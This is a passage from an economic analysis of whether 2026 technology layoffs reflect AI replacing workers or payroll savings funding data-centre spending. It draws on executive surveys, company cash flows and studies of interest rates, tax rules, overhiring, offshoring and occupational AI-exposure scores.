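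| Sector | Expected change due to AI, 2026 | Approximate workforce | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | −1.20% | 9 million | −111,000 |
| High-skill services | −0.51% | 53 million | −272,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | 22 million | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services | −0.12% | 52 million | −62,000 |
| Total | −0.37% | 136 million | −502,000 |

The margin of error runs from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs. It does not cover the uncertainty from using midpoints. If no firm chose a range larger than the smallest one, the total would be about 167,000 if every firm that chose it meant 1% instead of 3%, and about 837,000 if they all meant 5%. Firms that expected a change of less than 1% count as zero, which could push the estimate either way.

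The 502,000 figure is how much smaller the executives expected their workforces to be than they would have been without AI, after subtracting any jobs that AI added. It is not a forecast of layoffs, because a firm that leaves ten vacancies unfilled adds as much to it as one that dismisses ten people.

Executives' forecasts of sales, prices and wages have usually been close to what happened at their own firms, which gives their answers some credibility, but they have no such record on AI. Respondents to McKinsey's survey expected job reductions about twice as often as they later reported them. If finance chiefs overestimated in the same way, the true figure for 2026 would be well below 502,000.

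Answers to an open-ended question in the same survey show why the share of companies that cut jobs because of AI can be misleading. When asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of finance chiefs named some. Their firms expected AI to lower total employment by only 0.55% in 2026, and the other firms expected it to add 0.22%. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reports that 31% of companies had already reduced headcount through AI. That finding need not conflict with an average effect near zero, because many companies could each have cut only a handful of jobs.

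On a scale from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important), executives gave reducing labour costs an average score of 2.0 as a motive for investing in AI, against 2.9 for making production more efficient. The average for labour costs was 2.3 at large firms and 1.9 at small ones. Executives may prefer to describe planned job cuts as efficiency, so the difference between the two motives is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

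Baslandze and colleagues say that their results describe typical firms rather than the few that build AI infrastructure. Large firms in a follow-up survey planned to put only 13% of their 2026 AI spending into hardware, and most of the rest into subscriptions, services, training and custom software. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about Meta, Oracle or Amazon, where capital reallocation is most plausible.

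### Spending per employee and the missing question

A second survey by the Atlanta Fed asked about AI spending more directly. In March 2026 Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked executives what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and planned to spend in 2026, including software, hardware, training and technical support. Firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees gives about $280 billion.

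Spending plans varied widely between firms. More than half planned to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. The researchers capped the most extreme answers, and without the cap the average would have been $3,108. Even that average would imply a national total of about $420 billion, far less than the planned capex of the four largest technology companies. The comparison is loose, since their capex is worldwide and includes some things besides AI, but it suggests that such a survey captures little of the construction.

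At these amounts, the typical firm outside the technology giants has little reason to dismiss anyone to pay for AI, but a heavy spender might. If an average employee costs a firm $90,000 a year in pay and benefits, a firm that spends $200 per employee on AI could cover the bill by cutting about 0.2% of its payroll. A firm that spends $2,800 per employee would need to cut about 3%.

The executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next 12 months, by 0.8% for workers with degrees and 1.1% for workers without them. On the same $90,000 assumption, the planned rise in AI spending from 2025 to 2026, $710 per employee, equals 0.8% of payroll. Because this is close to the expected declines in hiring, they could reflect either AI doing the work or firms hiring less to pay for AI. The match may be a coincidence, and executives who took the survey question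 to be about automation would have left out the effect of AI spending on hiring.

Neither survey resolves this, because the researchers asked about spending and hiring separately and never asked whether one paid for the other. The closest evidence is a survey that The Next Web (2026) reported, in which 36% of executives said they were cutting their regular IT budgets to fund AI and 46% said they were finding new money for it. But cutting an IT budget can mean cancelling software licences rather than dismissing people, and the executives were not asked where the new money came from.

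A better survey would ask firms that had cut jobs whether AI now does most of the work those people did, and whether the firm would have kept them if its AI spending had cost it nothing. A firm that answers yes only to the first question has substituted AI for workers, while a yes only to the second points to reallocation. Firms that answer yes to both would be those where both causes were necessary, like company C in the earlier table. Executives might still shade their answers, but they would have less reason to in an anonymous survey than on an earnings call or in a state filing.

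## Payroll savings and data-centre spending in company accounts

The accounts of the big technology companies show that job cuts save far too little to pay for their data centres. Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May 2026 save it about $5 billion a year, and it expects to spend about $140 billion on capex in 2026. But $5 billion can still be enough to influence managers who are watching free cash flow, reported profit or a credit rating.

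### Cash coming in and going out

The table gives cash figures in billions of dollars. Meta's figures for the latest twelve months are summed from four quarterly reports, and Amazon's are the twelve-month totals in its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). Oracle's come from its annual report for the year to May 2025, before its big increase in spending.

| Company and period | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
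|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| Meta, year to September 2026 | 133.1 | 108.0 | 25.1 |
| Amazon, year to September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Oracle, year to May 2025 | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 |

Meta and Amazon are both taking in much more cash than before, but their capex has grown even faster. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to its year-end results (Amazon, 2026). In the twelve months to June 2026 it was minus $7.6 billion (Amazon, 2026), and three months later the deficit was more than five times as large.

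Microsoft and Alphabet have more room to spend. Fitzgerald put the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow at $62 billion in the year to September. Taking out Meta's $25 billion and Amazon's deficit leaves about $79 billion for the other two. But Alphabet's share is shrinking. It spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter alone (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

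Oracle was already spending all $21 billion of its cash from operations when it planned to raise capex to $50 billion. If that cash flow had not grown, it would have needed $29 billion from other sources.

### What the job cuts save

American companies rarely publish their total staff costs, but Meta reports them for each of its two business segments. The quarterly figures in OpenCapital's *Labor and Related Expense* add up to $50.7 billion for 2025. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of that year, 6% more than a year earlier, so it had about 76,600 on average. That is roughly $660,000 per employee, including benefits and, judging by its size, pay in shares.

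At that cost, cutting 8,000 jobs saves $5.3 billion a year. That is 3.8% of the midpoint of Meta's latest 2026 capex forecast of $135–145 billion, or about two weeks of spending. If Meta also saved the full cost of the 6,000 open roles it decided not to fill, the total would be $9.2 billion, or 6.6%.

The true saving is probably smaller. The average includes exceptionally well-paid AI researchers, and Meta was hiring more of them, so the people it dismissed probably cost less than the average. Cutting 8,000 jobs at $400,000 each would save $3.2 billion, or 2.3% of capex. The first-year saving is smaller still. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs in the second quarter, about $150,000 per person. If the employees left the payroll at the end of July on average, Meta would save five months of pay in 2026, or $2.2 billion at the higher average cost. Subtracting severance would leave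 about $1 billion, less than 1% of the year's capex.

Meta could not cover its 2026 capital expenditure with payroll savings even if it dismissed all its employees. It spent $50.7 billion on staff in 2025, equal to 36% of that expenditure.

Amazon doesn't disclose what its office staff cost. If each of the 30,000 people it cut cost $300,000 a year, the company would save $9 billion a year, or 4% of the $220 billion it plans to spend. At the same cost per job, Amazon would have to cut about 140,000 office jobs to bring its free cash flow back to zero.

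Job cuts could pay for a larger part of Oracle's spending. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that the cuts would free $8–10 billion a year, or 16–20% of Oracle's planned $50 billion of capex. That estimate looks too high for payroll alone, because it works out to $380,000 to $475,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs that Oracle cut. In the year to May 2025, Oracle's total operating expenses were about $40 billion, or $245,000 for each of its roughly 162,000 employees. Those expenses include electricity, marketing and depreciation as well as pay, and almost two-thirds of the staff worked outside the United States, where pay is often lower.

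| Company | Jobs cut | Assumed yearly cost per job | Yearly saving | Capex plan | Saving as share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8,000 | $660,000 | $5.3 billion | $140 billion | 4% |
| Amazon | 30,000 | $300,000 | $9 billion | $220 billion | 4% |
| Oracle | 21,000 | $245,000 | $5.1 billion | $50 billion | 10% |
| Oracle | 30,000 | $245,000 | $7.4 billion | $50 billion | 15% |

The last row uses 30,000 job cuts, the upper limit that The Next Web reported in March. Even with that many cuts and a high assumed cost per job, the saving is below TD Cowen's range. The bank may have assumed that Oracle would cut its most expensive staff, or it may have counted other savings, such as office space. Oracle's ratio is higher than Meta's mainly because Oracle employs about twice as many people and planned to spend about a third as much.

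Payroll cuts would pay for an even smaller share of spending in 2027. Analysts expect capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). At $400,000 per job, covering that increase would take about a million layoffs. Technology employers announced fewer than 180,000 in the first eleven months of 2026.

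### Where most of the money comes from

Meta's cash flow statement shows what paid for the data-centre construction instead. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 30.7 | 50.9 | +20.2 |
| Cash from operations | 49.6 | 64.1 | +14.5 |
| New long-term debt | 0 | 24.9 | +24.9 |
| Spending on share buybacks | 22.9 | 0 | −22.9 |

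Meta saved more by ending its buybacks than it added to capital spending. It also raised more than that by borrowing, and its cash and securities grew from $81.6 billion in December to $90.3 billion at the end of June. The June balance would have paid the 8,000 dismissed employees for 17 years, at a combined $5.3 billion a year.

Meta can raise far more money in other ways than it saves through the layoffs. Its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as the layoffs save in payroll in a year, and Gerut reports that Meta will redirect investment from the division to AI. Xinhua reports that Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund investment.

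Meta's staff costs also grew, reaching $14.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 24% more than a year earlier, while headcount rose only 1% (Meta, 2026). The increase of $2.8 billion is about twice what the May layoffs save per quarter. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that technical hires, particularly AI talent, had driven the growth in pay. Staff costs rose by 34% in the segment that includes Facebook and Instagram and fell by 8% at Reality Labs. So Meta was moving money between groups of employees as well as from employees to machines.

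The layoffs may have begun to slow that growth. Research and development costs, which include most engineers' pay, fell from $21.7 billion in the second quarter to $20.1 billion in the third, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). Up to $1.2 billion of the drop came from severance recorded only in the second quarter. The rest could be the first savings on pay, but third-quarter costs were still 32% higher than a year earlier.

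These figures rule out the simplest version of capital reallocation, in which payroll savings pay for the data centres. The money comes from growing sales, borrowing and forgone share buybacks. Managers may still have cut jobs because of the spending, even though the savings could not have paid for it.

### Free cash flow and fixed commitments

A modest payroll cut can turn a company's free cash flow from negative to positive if the figure is near zero. Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter. Its layoffs save about $1.3 billion a quarter in staff costs, but around 40% of that seems to be shares, which aren't paid in cash. The cash saving is therefore about $800 million a quarter, roughly equal to the second quarter's free cash flow.

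Managers have some reason to fear reporting negative free cash flow. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the day it reported its deficit, and D'Innocenzio mentions investors' worries about its cash burn. Eight days earlier, however, Meta had also reported negative free cash flow, and its shares had risen by more than 5%. Investors seem to tolerate a deficit when they like the rest of the results, so the pressure to cut payroll may not be constant.

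Much of the spending is also hard to reverse. At the end of March, Meta (2026) had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, and had made another $237.7 billion of commitments it could not cancel. Neither sum is included in its long-term debt. About $48 billion of the commitments falls due in 2027. In July, Meta also announced a joint venture with BlackRock to develop a large data centre in El Paso, Texas.

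Meta has to pay for these commitments even if sales disappoint, and payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce within months. The $5.3 billion saved by the layoffs is 11% of the $48 billion due in 2027, a significant share. The commitments would give managers a reason to cut jobs before cash ran short.

### Wages, depreciation and reported profit

Payroll savings affect profit much more than their size relative to capital spending suggests, because companies deduct wages from profit immediately but spread the cost of chips over several years as depreciation.

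Suppose a company cuts its annual payroll by 10 and spends the savings each year on chips that last five years. Its cash balance is the same as if it had kept the staff. If the chips bring in no revenue and the job cuts don't reduce it, profit before tax changes as follows:

| Year | Wages saved | Depreciation on the chips | Change in profit | Change in free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +8 | 0 |
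| 2 | 10 | 4 | +6 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first four years the company reports 20 more in profit than it otherwise would have, without having earned or saved anything. The advantage disappears in the fifth year, when the company deducts a full 10 for chips bought over five years. Managers who want to keep profit rising then have to find another saving or earn money from the chips.

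Meta is still early in this process. In the second quarter it spent $31.1 billion on capex and deducted only $6.4 billion for depreciation and similar charges, which was $2 billion more than a year earlier. The layoffs save $1.3 billion a quarter, enough to offset about two-thirds of that increase. A full year of these savings would cover about two weeks of capex, but they could hide most of the year's growth in depreciation from anyone who looks only at profit.

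When Meta reported its second-quarter results, it still expected operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund's study of companies close to missing their earnings forecasts suggests that managers will cut jobs to meet a profit target like this. But a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health cost Meta far more than the layoffs saved. It came to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, almost two years of those savings.

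The offset also won't last. If the assets Meta buys in 2026 last seven years on average, they will add $20 billion a year to depreciation once they are all in use, nearly four times what the layoffs save. To cover that from payroll, saving $660,000 per job, Meta would need to cut about 30,000 more jobs, close to half of its remaining staff. It is much more likely to rely on higher revenue.

Amazon has had less need to protect its profit. In the third quarter, it earned $28.1 billion in operating income at a record operating margin of 13.9%, while its free cash flow was deeply negative. The negative cash flow would be a strong reason for job cuts despite the high profit, but Amazon made its biggest cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, when free cash flow was still positive.

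### Oracle's credit rating

Borrowing costs give Oracle a stronger reason to cut payroll than Meta or Amazon has. In 2025 the rating agencies S&P and Moody's both placed it two steps above "junk", the grade that many bond funds are not allowed to hold. Its rating fell in 2026. A company rated close to junk pays more interest on new debt, and if its rating falls to junk, it loses some of its lenders.

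Lenders often compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Wages reduce these earnings, but the cost of chips does not, because it is recorded as depreciation, which this measure leaves out. Suppose a company owes 100 and earns 25 by this measure, so its debt is 4 times its earnings. If it moves 4 from payroll to chips, its earnings rise to 29 and its debt falls to about 3.4 times earnings, although it still owes 100. It would have to repay about 14 to reach the same ratio by reducing debt instead.

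A $5 billion saving could matter to Oracle's lenders even though it would pay for only a tenth of the company's planned capex. It would close about a sixth of the $29 billion gap between that capex and the cash Oracle was generating in 2025. Rating agencies also look at free cash flow, which doesn't improve if a company spends its payroll savings on chips.

Of the companies here, Oracle has the strongest financial case for reallocation, because its savings are larger relative to its spending and it depends more on lenders. At Meta and Amazon, payroll savings mostly help the figures that investors watch. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't distinguish reallocation from AI substitution, because a cut that AI made possible would have helped profit, cash and the credit rating by the same amount.

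### What the accounts leave out

The accounts group costs by department or business segment and give one total for headcount, so they don't show whether a company dismissed recruiters or programmers.

Company accounts also do not show who now does the work of laid-off employees, even when revenue per employee rises. At Meta, that figure rose by about 29% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but the company also showed 14% more advertisements and charged 12% more for each, which together explain almost all of its revenue growth. AI may have helped by choosing better advertisements to show, but the laid-off employees had not been doing that work by hand.

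Capex figures don't separate the chips that do employees' work from those that serve customers. Meta uses its chips to train its models, select what users see and run its assistant. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company might also sell computing power directly.

Payments to other companies for the use of their AI models are a smaller item but may be a better clue. Li named these third-party token costs as one of the main reasons that Meta's expenses grew in the second quarter, and some of them probably pay for tools that employees use. If companies published this spending for each department alongside staff costs and output, outsiders could look for substitution where staff costs fell, spending on AI tools rose and the work continued.

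## Overhiring, interest rates, tax rules and offshoring as rival causes

Technology companies would probably have cut some jobs in these years even without AI. They hired heavily during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose faster than they had in four decades. A tax change made programmers more expensive to employ, and some work moved to cheaper countries. An estimate of AI's effect depends on how many of the layoffs these other causes explain.

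### Tech vacancies since 2020

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American tech job postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, fell steeply until the end of 2023 and then drifted lower. In July 2025 they were 36% below their February 2020 level. Nearly half of the net fall from the peak came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Postings were still at least a third above their pre-pandemic level at that point, so the drop below that level came entirely afterwards.

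A later analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings for software developers, who make up part of the tech category, rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer postings are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. Other occupations that AI could affect also recovered more than average over that year, after falling the most since 2022.

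The rebound is a useful test because whatever caused the fall must have weakened or been offset. It fits poorly with the simplest form of AI substitution, in which better coding tools steadily reduce the need for programmers. It fits better with the idea that companies build more software when it becomes cheaper to make, or that AI replaces junior staff while raising demand for senior ones.

Indeed's figures are less reliable for the largest employers. In *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, an article in his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely found only 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed in early 2025, while Microsoft's own listings had more than 1,000 with the word "software" in them. The series therefore describes the market for programmers better than it describes hiring at the companies behind the biggest layoffs.

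### Overhiring

A company that needs 100 programmers and loses 10 a year normally advertises 10 jobs a year. If it overhires in a boom and ends up with 120, it can advertise nothing for two years while the surplus leaves. Overhiring can therefore push vacancies well below their normal level even though the amount of work hasn't changed. This effect ends when the surplus is gone, which happens sooner if the company also lays people off.

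Overhiring is a convincing explanation for the layoffs of 2023 but a weaker one for those of 2026, because any surplus from the hiring boom would by then be about four years old. The surplus could last that long only if few people left or companies put off dealing with it.

Estimates of the surplus from overhiring vary. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that tech employment moved in line with private employment from 2007 to 2019, expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since. Indeed Hiring Lab found that employment in computer and mathematical occupations was still 19% above its 2019 level in 2024, compared with 2.4% for all jobs. By that measure, companies could still have had surplus workers to lay off.

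California has lost more tech jobs than it gained in the boom, according to Apricitas' *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs*. Tech employment there grew by 60,000 between the start of 2020 and mid-2022, then fell by 71,000 over three years. Some of those jobs moved to states such as Texas and Florida, so the decline is not purely a correction for overhiring.

Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, compared the headcount of nine leading software companies with the headcount their revenue would predict based on the pre-2020 pattern. In 2022 the companies had slightly more employees than predicted, but the excess was gone by the end of 2023. Two years later they had about 185,000 fewer than predicted, a gap of 16%. If he is right, overhiring can't explain these companies' later cuts. However, revenue also rises when a company raises its prices or sells more computing power, and neither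 requires many more staff.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that overstaffing goes far beyond pandemic hiring. Fortune (2026) reports his view that every large company has at least 25% too many people, and many have 75% too many. A company with 75% too many could dismiss 43% of its staff without losing any output, slightly more than the share Block cut. These figures are his impressions, and he invests in technology companies. If companies were always this overstaffed, something else must explain why they cut staff in 2026.

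According to SocialTalent's *Tech’s Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume*, Enrico Moretti told the Financial Times that crediting AI with greater efficiency was "an easy way out" for executives who had overhired. His claim is about executives' motives, so it can't establish whether AI did the work.

Oxford Economics reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in January 2026 the firm found that it generally wasn't. According to *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm also pointed out that employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI.

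The test can rule out replacement on a very large scale, but it is unreliable for detecting anything smaller. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026 amount to about 0.1% of American workers. Even if AI had taken over every one of those jobs, national output per worker would have risen by only about 0.1%.

The test also counts against Oxford Economics' own explanation. Dismissing people a company never needed raises output per worker, so slow productivity growth is also evidence against a large correction of overhiring. But productivity has risen in office-based industries. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that they have been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output has grown. It lists overhiring, streamlining and automation as causes, and the productivity figures don't show how much each contributed.

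A rebound in vacancies fits the overhiring explanation, because companies should start hiring again once the surplus staff are gone. The mix of jobs fits less well, because a company returning to normal hiring should also start recruiting juniors again.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates hurt technology companies because much of their value lies in profits they expect years from now. A software project that will pay $100 in ten years is worth $82 today at an interest rate of 2%, and only $51 at 7%. Start-ups suffer most, since they depend on investors who can now earn a decent return elsewhere.

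Job postings began to fall at about the time interest rates began to rise. The US Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, according to *Looking for the Ladder* by Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed. They argue that exposed workers cluster in industries that are sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of the most exposed fifth of workers are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the reason.

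Indeed's local figures also suggest that the wider economy mattered. In early 2025, tech postings were 28% below their pre-pandemic level in Austin and 51% below it in Boston, while other postings were up 11% in Austin and down 8% in Boston. Cities with weak hiring overall tended to have the largest falls in tech postings. But the fall in tech hiring could also have weakened other hiring, because restaurants and shops in a city such as San Francisco lose customers when tech companies stop hiring there.

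Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached a different conclusion about exposed jobs in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They compared each occupation's AI exposure with an earlier estimate of how strongly its employment responds to interest rates, and found that AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They then split occupations into those more and less sensitive to rates. In both groups, the most AI-exposed jobs lost more young workers than the average job.

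They acknowledge two limits of their interest-rate estimates. The estimates use broader occupational groups than the AI scores, so programmers may be assigned the same estimate as workers who respond quite differently to rate changes. The estimates also cover workers of all ages, and young people may be more vulnerable when rates rise.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study, by Zens and colleagues, for the opposite view. It found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. The two readings may be compatible, because the 2020 study was probably about older kinds of automation, which mostly affected routine work rather than the jobs a language model can do.

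Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably contributed to the early losses. They reran their analysis with firm-time fixed effects, which remove anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally in a given period, such as a hiring freeze after a rise in borrowing costs. With these controls, the decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

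Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, estimates how much interest rates contributed to the decline in early-career employment. The paper uses administrative records that link workers to employers, grouped by industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker measured how industries had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy, then added up the effects of the changes through 2023. Those effects may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, or at most 3 percentage points if that share applies to the whole 12%.

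The changes in rates didn't explain why hiring fell so quickly. But this method measures only surprises in monetary policy. Businesses expected much of the rise in rates, so the estimate could miss some of the resulting drop in hiring and understate the full effect of higher rates. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* finds a larger role for the economy as a whole. It concludes that the business cycle is the main influence on young workers' outcomes, and that rising demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share of the recent deterioration.

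The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, which should have helped hiring recover. Software postings recovered, but postings overall kept falling. This fits Iscenko and Curto Millet's view that software jobs are unusually sensitive to rates. It is puzzling if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive.

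Interest rates are a poor explanation for the 2026 layoffs at the largest companies. Gergely, who thinks rates explain most of the fall in software vacancies, notes that they don't account for cutbacks at highly profitable companies such as Microsoft and Meta. Expensive borrowing should also have discouraged long-lived investments like data centres, but these companies were increasing such investments at a record pace.

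### The tax treatment of software

Before the 2022 tax year, American companies could deduct programmers' salaries from their taxable profits in the year they paid them. Section 174 of the tax code then required companies to spread software development costs over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad.

Before the change, a start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on American programmers owed no tax, because it had made no profit. The new rule spread the deduction for that spending over five years and allowed only half a year's share in the first, so the start-up could deduct just $100,000. That left a taxable profit of $900,000 and, at the 21% corporate rate, a tax bill of $189,000. If its income and spending stayed the same, the bill would shrink each year and disappear in the sixth. A large, profitable company could easily pay such a bill, but a small one might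 have to lay off one or two programmers.

Gergely thinks the rule reduced American hiring but wasn't the main cause of the fall in software vacancies. Vacancies fell similarly in Britain and France, although the rule applied only to companies that pay American tax. The comparison is imperfect because American companies also employ programmers in London and Paris and had to spread those costs over fifteen years. He also argues that the rule came too late to explain a decline that began in 2022, but he dates the rule to 2023. Vacancies actually peaked within months of the rule taking effect, although many companies expected Congress to cancel it before they had to pay.

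Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, effective from the start of that tax year, and kept the fifteen-year rule for work abroad. American software postings rose afterwards, as they should have if the tax had been holding back hiring. But software's share of all postings also rose without such a tax cut in most of the other large developed economies that Indeed Hiring Lab examined, though not in Germany or France. The reversal may have helped the American rebound without causing most of it.

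The tax is very unlikely to have caused the 2026 layoffs, because its reversal made American programmers cheaper to employ just before companies dismissed many of them. The same law let companies deduct the full cost of chips and other equipment immediately. That left them with more cash for data centres, so any influence the tax code had on these layoffs may have come through capital reallocation.

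### Offshoring

Offshoring is the hardest of these causes to measure, because no official series counts the jobs that American companies move abroad each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once asked employers that carried out mass layoffs whether they were moving the work, but it ended that programme in 2013. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes figures on American multinationals' employment in other countries, with a lag of roughly two years.

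More current trade statistics show that American imports of services related to cloud computing and data storage more than doubled from 2021 to 2024. That is consistent with companies sending technical work abroad to save money, but the figure is in dollars and is a poor measure of jobs. A company that rents storage from a foreign supplier adds to the total without moving any programming jobs abroad.

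Job advertisements in other countries offer a rough check on offshoring, because they should have risen wherever American companies moved their vacancies. Gergely found that Canadian software vacancies followed almost the same path as American ones, and that those in Britain, France and Germany also ended up below their 2020 level. Only Australia's were higher. That rules out a large shift to most of these countries, but the comparison doesn't include India, where many American companies have large engineering offices.

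Offshoring and AI substitution tend to affect the same people. Work that a company can send to Bangalore usually happens on a screen, follows written instructions and needs little contact with colleagues, and AI also handles such work well. Losses among junior American programmers therefore can't be attributed to one cause or the other without data from abroad. Junior vacancies in India should also fall if AI is doing the work, but rise if the work has moved there.

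American software postings rebounded while the overall job market shrank, which is evidence against offshoring as a growing cause. But companies advertised mostly senior American jobs in the year to May 2026, as they would if they were keeping senior engineers at home and hiring juniors abroad. Many companies publish their domestic and foreign headcounts in annual reports, which could help distinguish the causes. Offshoring should reduce domestic headcount and raise foreign headcount, while reallocation to data centres should reduce the total.

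### How the baseline year changes the estimate

Every estimate of missing jobs depends on what level is treated as normal. Software job postings in June 2026 were almost 15% higher than in February 2025, 27.5% lower than in February 2020 and about two-thirds below their 2022 peak. All three figures are accurate, but the first could be used to show a recovery, the second a slump and the third a collapse.

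The same problem affects the most prominent recent estimate. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report estimated that America had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The report concluded that the shortfall came mostly from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

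The result depends on the baseline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million. The table shows three possible baselines, the last of which assumes, for illustration, that white-collar jobs would normally grow by 300,000 a year.

| Baseline | Expected jobs now | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth path of 2005–19 | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| April 2023 level, with no growth | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
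| April 2023 level, growing by 300,000 a year | 33.65 million | 1.75 million |

The April 2023 baselines treat the pandemic boom as normal. The 2005–19 path avoids that, but it assumes that growth would have continued at the same pace for another seven years. It also depends on the years chosen. If a different period had shown growth of 50,000 more jobs a year, the shortfall would have been about 350,000 jobs larger.

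None of these baselines isolates AI. The researchers warn that the 1.5 million includes jobs lost to higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring, and it would also include any jobs that moved abroad. White-collar job growth might have slowed anyway as the population aged. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, which makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but a cause that affects offices more than hospitals could still be responsible.

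For entry-level work, the report uses a different baseline, the average for 2021 to 2026. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below that average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. The baseline includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when companies may have been unusually willing to hire beginners. A comparison with 2019 would show whether entry-level jobs had become scarce or had only returned to their usual share.

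## Studies of occupations exposed to AI

A shortfall in office jobs can have many causes, so economists look for a pattern that AI should produce and other causes should not. If AI is reducing employment, occupations whose tasks it can do should shrink relative to occupations it barely helps with, and the gap should widen as AI spreads. To test this, researchers score each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or is already used for.

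The method is good at separating the effects of AI from a general slump, but much worse at separating AI substitution from capital reallocation, because a firm that needs money for data centres may cut the same jobs that score high on AI exposure.

### How an exposure score is built

Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. A feasibility score measures how many of those tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks for one widely used set of scores, published in 2024.

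An observed-use score also reflects what people do with AI. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built one from conversations with its chatbot, Claude. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a task scores highly if AI could do most of it, it appears in the usage data, and people mostly hand it over to AI instead of using AI as a helper. Handing a task over counts in full and getting help with it counts half, according to Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026). The Anthropic researchers then weight each task by the time workers spend on it.

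Suppose a support agent spends 40% of the day on routine questions that people now hand to AI, 30% on difficult letters that people draft with AI's help, and 30% on phone calls that AI doesn't handle. The score is 0.40 plus half of 0.30, or 0.55. That would be unusually high, since about 40% of American workers are in occupations that score zero and fewer than 10% are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

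In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, Yale Budget Lab researchers compared feasibility scores with Claude usage and found little correlation. Coding dominated the Claude conversations, while lawyers and doctors used AI much less than the feasibility scores suggest, partly because of regulation and liability.

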